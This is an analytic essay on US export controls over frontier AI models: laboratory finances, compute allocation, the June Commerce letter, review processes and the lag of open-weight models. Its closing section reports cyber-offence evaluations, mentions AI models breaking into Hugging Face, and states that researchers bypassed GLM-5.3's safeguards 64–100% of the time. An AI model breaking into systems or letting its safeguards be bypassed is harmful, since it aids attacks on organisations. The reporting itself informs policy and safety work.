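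Anthropic told investors that export restrictions are a risk to its business. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the company's warnings, including that controls like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not forecasts. Investors still have reason to care. UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, published during the June suspension, argued that lasting restrictions could make laboratories less willing to invest in better models, though the bank did not expect the restrictions to last.

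Anthropic accepts some loss of revenue to enforce its rules. Customers who broke them brought in roughly 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), and the company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. That share is roughly $2 billion, and losing every foreign customer would cost five or six times as much.

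### Money and machines from abroad

Foreign investors could in principle press a laboratory to keep serving their countries, but Anthropic does not depend on them much at present. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In November it completed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A company the founders control has 50.1% of the shareholder votes, so a foreign fund that bought shares could not outvote them.

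OpenAI needs outside money more. It lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. So Emirati investment in OpenAI's American data centres probably gives Abu Dhabi some influence.

Even Anthropic's cash is small next to its obligations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had promised to spend $895.4 billion on compute. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its suppliers, and it probably has more room to grow abroad. *Anthropic招股书公开* (罗, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of large American companies,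 but only a little over 30% of the Forbes Global 2000, a worldwide list.

Most of this money will go to American suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. An exception is Nscale, a British cloud company. Anthropic agreed to lease Nvidia chips from Nscale and the American company Lambda for up to $86 billion in total, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书透露大量信息* (2026). Suppliers may have data centres outside their home countries, and it is unclear how much of Anthropic's future capacity will be abroad. The more capacity it has in a foreign country, the more that country's government could demand in return for power and land.

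### Why another customer uses up chips

Selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but the cost of serving another customer with a hosted model depends on how busy the chips are. Each group of chips keeps the model in memory and answers many requests at once. While a group has room, another request adds little cost. When all the groups are full, the laboratory has to find more chips, make someone wait, or take chips from other work.

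Customers in different time zones compete less for chips. It is midnight in San Francisco when it is nine in the morning in Oslo, so a Norwegian firm can use chips that American offices don't need then. The firm may still have to compete with the laboratory's researchers, who can leave experiments running overnight.

Anthropic was short of chips in 2026. It told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute" (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). It had asked its cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide, and it said they increasingly saw it as a competitor. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which took it from an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. It even agreed to rent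 up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX, which owns the rival laboratory xAI.

Leicht says that leading developers have repeatedly run short of computing capacity and cut back what they offer. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describing a "vertical wall of demand", but also mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some of its own targets for users and revenue. Customers notice a shortage mainly through usage limits such as Astra's, which rise as a customer spends more.

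New model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), although a company with more customers than it can serve would normally charge more. Efficiency may be part of the reason, since Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic may also have accepted earning less from each chip for a while to keep customers from moving to OpenAI.

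The shortage could also turn into a surplus. In late September, Anthropic had known computing commitments of $518 billion and had to pay about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. If demand fell short of expectations, the company would be paying for idle chips, and foreign customers would become more valuable to it.

Paying customers appear to use only a modest part of Anthropic's compute. In the first half of 2026, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 85%. That puts the direct costs at about $2.4 billion, while the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Even if the direct costs were all for compute, they would be only about 27% of that spending. Most of the rest presumably went on research and training. If foreign customers accounted for a third of that 27%, cutting them off would free about 9% of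 Anthropic's compute and lose a third of its revenue. If training took only half of Anthropic's compute, as UBS estimates it does across all AI, the freed share would be about 17%.

A laboratory that stopped serving foreign customers would use the freed chips for something else, so it would lose only the difference between what those customers pay and what the next-best use of the chips is worth.

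### Three uses for one stock of chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing capacity for the coming month. It can use them to serve customers at home, serve customers abroad or do its own research. The table shows what each customer would pay per unit and what the laboratory thinks each research project is worth.

| Use | Units wanted | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| American drug company | 30 | $12 |
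| Norwegian engineering firm | 20 | $10 |
| Main research project | 40 | $9 |
| American retail chain | 20 | $6 |
| Kenyan call centre | 15 | $5 |
| Second research project | 20 | $4 |

Together they want 145 units. A laboratory that wants the most value starts with the most valuable use and works down until the chips run out. The drug company, the Norwegian firm and the main research project get everything they asked for. The American retail chain gets half, and the call centre and the second project get nothing.

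The Kenyan call centre loses out because it offers less, not because of its nationality. But firms in poorer countries will often have less to offer, so scarcity could still exclude firms in Nairobi more than firms in Oslo. Leicht doubts that European firms will outbid American ones either, because many other obstacles limit what European firms can earn from software.

If the government banned all foreign sales, the laboratory would lose the $200 that the Norwegian firm pays. It would sell ten of the freed units to the retail chain for $60 and give the other ten to the second research project, which values them at $40. The ban would therefore cost the laboratory $100, half of the lost revenue. If enough other Americans were waiting to buy at nearly $10 a unit, the ban would cost the laboratory almost nothing.

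Now suppose foreign sales remain legal but bring $5 a unit in extra costs, such as export lawyers, identity checks and the risk of angering officials. The Norwegian firm still offers $10 a unit, but the laboratory would keep only $5 of that, so it sells ten units to the retail chain for $6 each instead. The Norwegian firm loses them because it is foreign, even though it offered more. In practice, much of the cost of a legal review is the same for a small customer as for a large one, so small foreign firms would suffer most.

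Research could also become more valuable, because better models speed up work on their successors. Suppose the main project is now worth $20 a unit and the second $11. The next table shows how many units each customer gets, with and without the extra costs. The call centre gets none in any of these cases.

| Situation | Drug company | Norwegian firm | Retail chain | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
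| Price alone decides | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Foreign sales cost $5 more | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Research is worth more | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Both changes | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 |

When only research becomes more valuable, the laboratory stops supplying the retail chain before it cuts any of the Norwegian firm's units. When foreign sales also cost more, it cuts off the Norwegian firm instead and gives the retail chain its ten units back. If the laboratory had enough projects worth more than $12 a unit to fill all its chips, it would stop selling to anyone, including the American drug company.

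Research does not yet seem to be crowding out customers at Anthropic. The company spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue, but revenue was growing considerably faster than research spending. This could change quickly if AI takes over more of the research.

### Laws that would put Americans first

In 2025, some members of Congress proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Congress left the proposal out of the annual defence bill it passed that December.

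The next defence bill restricts China more directly. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had agreed to add three chip measures to it. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. Press accounts describe limits on Chinese access but do not mention priority for American buyers. The ban might help a data centre in Norway, because Nvidia would have more chips to sell elsewhere.

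Leicht thought the same idea might spread from chips to models, but Congress has not passed such a law. In June the government let American organisations have Mythos 5 first, but it cited security, not a chip shortage.

A law giving Americans priority could be harmless to foreigners one year and shut them out the next, depending on how much the laboratory values its own research. Suppose the laboratory in the example must serve every American who will pay before it serves any foreigner. With research at its original value, the laboratory would give the retail chain its full 20 units and keep serving the Norwegian firm. It would take the extra ten units from its main research project, because the Norwegian firm's $10 exceeds the project's $9. With research at its higher value, the laboratory would drop the Norwegian firm, since keeping it would require also giving the retail chain chips that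 the laboratory's researchers value more.

### The figures that are missing

The most useful data would be each laboratory's revenue from each country and the number of chips it uses to serve that country. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its annual reports should show how the foreign share of its revenue changes, but probably not how many chips its foreign customers use. OpenAI's figures would become available only if it went public or volunteered them.

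Waiting times would show whether a customer's nationality affects its access when capacity runs short. If a Norwegian firm waits longer than an American firm paying the same price for the same model, rules or politics are probably involved. If both wait equally long, the laboratory is rationing by price. The laboratories must have records of waiting times, because they track each customer's use to enforce their limits.

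Outsiders would also need to know how much laboratories think an extra chip is worth to their researchers. A laboratory that charged its research teams for chips would have an internal price to compare with what customers pay. If that price rose well above what most customers could afford, both foreign and American buyers would have reason to worry about losing access.

Anthropic may already have some relevant evidence from June, when customers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. Its revenue growth slowed in the following quarter but was still nearly 50%. The published totals do not separate foreign customers from American ones. If foreign customers came back more slowly than Americans, the company would have learned that even a brief interruption can reduce its sales abroad.

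## Whether the US government can block foreign users

A laboratory can keep its foreign customers only while its own government allows it, however much it earns abroad. In June 2026 the US government cut foreign customers off from two models in a single evening. The law may not have allowed this, but no court ruled on it. Officials have also delayed foreign access simply by asking for a delay.

### What counts as an export

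The Commerce Department controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, a company normally needs a licence only if it exports a commodity, software or "technology" (information needed to develop, produce or use something) and BIS has restricted that item, its destination or its user.

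Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States, for example by copying software to a server in Frankfurt. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export". The law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a laboratory that shows controlled technology to a Kenyan engineer in Chicago has exported that technology to Kenya. US permanent residents don't count as foreign, so a Kenyan with a green card could see the technology without a licence.

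A doctor in Lyon who asks Claude to check a discharge letter receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered a similar service in an advisory opinion. It told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, so the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to a foreigner who runs a program on an American server. The user sends data and gets results back, so "there is no export of software".

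Both opinions left the government some room to restrict foreign users. The first warned providers not to knowingly help anyone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons, and the second said that such a service might still export technology. But companies relied on the opinions for years, and both were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. Officials feared that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks.

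The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). Exporting the weights of a model above it would have required a licence for any destination, and BIS would normally have refused one except for exports to 18 allies, including Norway, Japan, France and Britain. An exception allowed companies based in those countries or the United States to receive weights without a licence in most of the world. A Kenyan bank would have had little chance of getting a copy of Claude to run on its own machines, but it could still have used Claude over the internet, because the rule controlled copies of the weights and not use of the model.

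The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Commerce had still not formally repealed the rule, although lawyers and journalists have often described it as rescinded. It remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. If the control on weights is still in the code, a future administration could probably revive it faster than it could write a new one.

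### The June letter as a legal act

In June 2026, Commerce used a faster tool, sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter that covered every foreign person in the world. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports, and they take effect without public consultation. It had regularly used them to stop chip firms from supplying particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

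The letter formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. But the law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not have obtained licences for all its foreign users in that time, so for customers the requirement worked as a ban until Commerce relaxed it.

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner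 regardless of country. It is hard to see how the military intelligence regulation applies to civilian users such as French hospitals.

The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff through the deemed-export rule. Commerce had a better legal case there, because an engineer who works with the weights has access to the technology itself. In 2011 BIS said that foreign technicians could maintain a cloud company's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data, but warned that their access to other controlled technology might need a licence, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

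Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban would lock out most of the engineers. This overstates the effect, since many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a ban could still exclude some of the people best able to fix the fault that worried officials.

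Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers and any use of it. The table shows how controlling each would affect a Norwegian engineering firm that uses an American model over the internet.

| What Commerce controls | Effect on the Norwegian firm | Legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Small, if the laboratory can serve it from the United States | Strongest |
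| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | The model refuses some requests | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | The firm loses the model | Weakest |

An export control on model weights would affect customers who need local processing more than those who can use servers in the US. Anthropic runs some models in data centres in Europe and Asia, and sending the weights there appears to be an ordinary export. A hospital in Lyon that has to keep patient records in Europe might lose access to a model that a Norwegian firm without that requirement could still use on a server in Virginia.

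To control answers, Commerce could argue that a model that writes attack code gives the user information needed to make something the regulations already cover. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify any controlled product the models helped people develop or use.

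Commerce could defend a control on all use by pointing to distillation. If a user can train a rival model on enough of Claude's answers, access to Claude arguably gives away its technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from the version a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code but still exempts the version a computer runs. This gives the Kenyan engineer in Chicago a good argument against such a control. It helps the doctor in Lyon less, because the exemption applies only to releases inside the United States. Her best defence is the 2014 opinion that using a program on an American server does not export it.

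The president could also use sanctions, which already stop American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the emergency-powers law that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the legal case for using sanctions this way is even weaker than the case for export controls.

### Why no court decided the question

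Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the directive cancelled. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once its foreign staff could use the models again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. The next company to receive such a letter, or lose a model because of one, will have to make the legal argument anew.

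Anthropic negotiated instead of suing and got the controls lifted in 18 days. It was already in court over the government's separate decision early in 2026 to label it a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from dealing with it. In April an appeals court refused to suspend the label. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later examined the government's reasons and found the record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

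That dispute concerned different laws, but it suggests how a court fight over export controls might go. Judges may eventually examine the government's evidence closely, but a bank that loses access to a model cannot count on regaining it within a month.

Commerce dropped its licence requirement on 30 June but still claims the power to impose one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process. Mayer Brown thinks BIS could instead publish a general control with technical thresholds, using a holding category for new technologies.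 Foreign customers would then know in advance which models they might lose.

### How a request can cause a delay

The voluntary process comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

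The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic ten days later without formally contradicting the president. Foreign organisations can in principle become trusted partners, but the order's plans for wider access to defensive tools name only American beneficiaries, such as state authorities, rural hospitals and community banks.

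On 4 August the White House presented a more detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the text, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Foreign customers therefore can't tell which future models will go through the process.

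Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so a Chinese developer could publish a rival model while an American one is under review. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit access by the laboratory's employees. If these restrictions stop the laboratory from using the model in its research, the laboratory has a strong reason to want a short review, which would help customers everywhere.

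Officials also influence who gets access next. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place on the list as one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

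The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that in October there were still no public criteria for choosing partners. It recommends that the government publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also recommends bringing in outside experts to assess models, because the National Security Agency now both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. With published criteria, a Norwegian power company could at least find out whether applying was worthwhile, though it could qualify only if the criteria allowed foreign applicants.

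Suppose a laboratory finishes a covered model on 1 March. The government tests it for 30 days, and then forty approved American organisations use it for a month while the laboratory adjusts its safeguards. General sale begins on 1 May. The Norwegian engineering firm, like any unapproved American start-up, gets the model two months after the laboratory finished it and a month after any approved American competitor. The Norwegian firm cannot apply for a licence or challenge an order in court, because the government has only made requests.

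The thirteen-day wait for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a shorter version of this path, and the White House's September request about British testers worked the same way.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the executive order "voluntary in form". A laboratory can refuse, but it may then face export controls like those Commerce imposed in June. Rozenshtein recounts a claim by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic disputes that the weakness was serious.

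### Telling foreigners from Americans

In June, Anthropic shut out its American customers along with its foreign ones because it had no reliable way to tell them apart. For seventeen years, official advice had been that providers of computing services over the internet did not need to ask whether their customers were foreign. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Anthropic already asks some users for a passport or other identity document.

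Even a genuine passport does not show whether its holder is restricted. A Kenyan passport may belong to a permanent resident of the United States, whom the June letter did not restrict, so a laboratory would also have to check immigration papers. It would then have to stop approved users from sharing their accounts. This is practical for a few thousand security specialists, but for everyone with a chatbot subscription it would be expensive and would probably drive away many Americans.

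On 26 June, Commerce allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, using an easier method that only required Anthropic to know which organisation an account belonged to. Its second letter listed the approved organisations in an annex and let their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, use the model, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A Kenyan analyst at a listed American bank could therefore have used Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted bank could not.

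This method works less well when customers buy through another company. A cloud company knows which business it bills, but often not who uses that business's software. If an American accounting product uses Claude and has subscribers in Oslo, Anthropic may see only the accounting company. To block the subscribers, the government would have to make every reseller and software firm check its own customers, or Anthropic would have to stop supplying firms that could not do so.

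Foreign users can also hide their location. A virtual private network sends a user's traffic through another country, and a foreign company can open an account through an American intermediary. Payment and phone checks make this harder but not impossible. Anthropic does not serve China, yet it has accused Chinese laboratories of using its models' outputs to train their own.

A ban would work best against the users who worry officials least. A hospital in Lyon, which has lawyers and auditors, would not give a false address to get a better chatbot, but a foreign spy agency would. Such evasion would seriously weaken a ban meant to keep a hacking tool from hostile governments. It would matter much less for a ban meant to give American firms an economic advantage, because most of their foreign competitors would obey.

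The Commerce Department would have to rely on the AI laboratories to do most of the checking of users. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but that money would also have to cover chips and everything else the bureau controls.

### What new laws would change

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Commerce sent its June letter. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have this power. If it became law, it would remove the best legal objection to the June order. It would not by itself cut off the doctor in Lyon, because BIS would still have to control the model she uses. But if the old control on weights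 is still in the regulations, BIS might have most of the authority it needs.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, as arguing that AI governance belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The framework could give foreign customers clearer notice of restrictions, but it would not give them a right to use a model, and a civilian agency could still favour Americans.

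Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law would apply regardless of the user's nationality. A model too dangerous to sell abroad would normally be too dangerous to sell in the United States, so foreigners would lose access together with American voters and companies, who could press for its return. The same is true of the waiting period he proposed in November for using new models in AI research. Foreign customers would be worse off if Congress let the government exempt Americans when it blocks a model.

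### How long a block could last

The administration had its own reasons to end the June controls quickly. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns of lost sales. Members of both parties also questioned Kessler about how BIS works. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

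Allies had fewer ways to resist. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to the models. The think tank CEPA says the episode angered Europeans. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks they should not treat it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if it was a mistaken response. If he is right and Washington was not trying to harm its allies, they have a reasonable chance of negotiating exemptions. Their hospitals and banks would still have to plan for another sudden loss of access.

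The administration's inconsistency makes planning difficult. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it postponed signing the executive order in May over concerns about competitiveness. Less than a month later, it shut down an American company's best products. Rozenshtein reports that the administration had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, publicly celebrated the shutdown order. A foreign firm's access may therefore depend partly on its supplier's relationship with the White House.

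Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials fall back on emergency controls and private pressure because they lack a standard process for assessing a model's risks and choosing a proportionate remedy. These two tools differ in how long the government could keep using them. An emergency ban on a model that millions of people already use angers customers and reduces revenue from the first day. Leaving a foreign power company off the list for a new cybersecurity model costs the laboratory very little, and most of its other customers would never notice, so the administration could probably keep up that kind of exclusion for years.

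## How far behind the followers are

When Washington leaves a foreign power company off a list, the company's loss depends on how soon another developer offers it an equally good model. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American models on sale. Other measurements put followers two to ten months behind, and they differ partly because they count different things.

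### From points to months

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150, has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals almost seven months of progress. But Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 and put the lag at only four months.

The two answers differ because the leaders advance in jumps. Suppose a closed model reaches 150 in January, another reaches 158 in April, and an open-weight model reaches 150 in May. The open model is four months behind if we look back to when a closed model first reached 150, and almost seven months behind if we estimate how long it would take to gain the remaining 8 points at the average speed. For a hospital in Lyon that has lost its American model, the first figure is more useful because it shows how dated the replacement's capabilities are.

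Individual scores are less precise than they look. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's score from the previous August and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November, which puts it roughly five to eight months behind. But Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Some of the error probably shifts all the scores in the same direction, so the gap between two models is more certain than either score.

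Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It uses METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open models did, which is about 0.8 of a doubling. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has a reason to understate the gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

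### The latest figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, the lag is the number of days from when a closed model on sale first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day for each day without a better open model. Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points.

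| Scale | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Progress Index | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | 71 days at release |
| Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days at release |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
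| Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Customers willing to use Moonshot's own service could use K3.1 Pro from 23 October, only 52 days after Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Buyers who refused Chinese models had to wait longer, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi.

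Followers have not been catching up steadily. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts the lag on the Intelligence Index at almost ten months in December 2024 and two to three and a half months by mid-2026. But Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and slightly more in early 2026. Meta was also as close in 2024 as Moonshot was this autumn.

### Why the tests can mislead

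Developers can prepare for tests they know. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind where the questions were private, but only 4 to 6 months behind where they were public. This suggests that public scores make followers look closer than they are. Developers also choose which results to advertise. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

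Fable's scores are also lower than the underlying model could achieve. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis tests Fable 5 as customers get it, with an older model answering whatever the safeguards block. All these comparisons date models from their public release, though developers may have them earlier. If Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1 three months before customers did, Kimi K3.1 Pro was five months behind Anthropic, rather than two, when its weights came out.

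Intelligence Index scores from different months may not be comparable. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 53 in August, and the much stronger Fable 5.1 scored 53 in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

Other features of the tests make followers look worse than a customer would find them. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Those models are also cheaper, so the same budget pays for more attempts. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

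A weaker model can also be more useful than a stronger one that refuses the task. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Whether hacking skills take longer to copy

American laboratories and officials have withheld hacking ability more than any other, so withholding would be more effective if followers lagged further behind in hacking. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI 2026). Their main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged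 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The best models managed to run arbitrary code on the target for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do to a well-run bank. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did.

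Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much stronger hacking model, in mid-August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly six months after most Anthropic employees had an early version of it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on 100 of Anthropic's exploitation tasks. GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Using simple techniques, the researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

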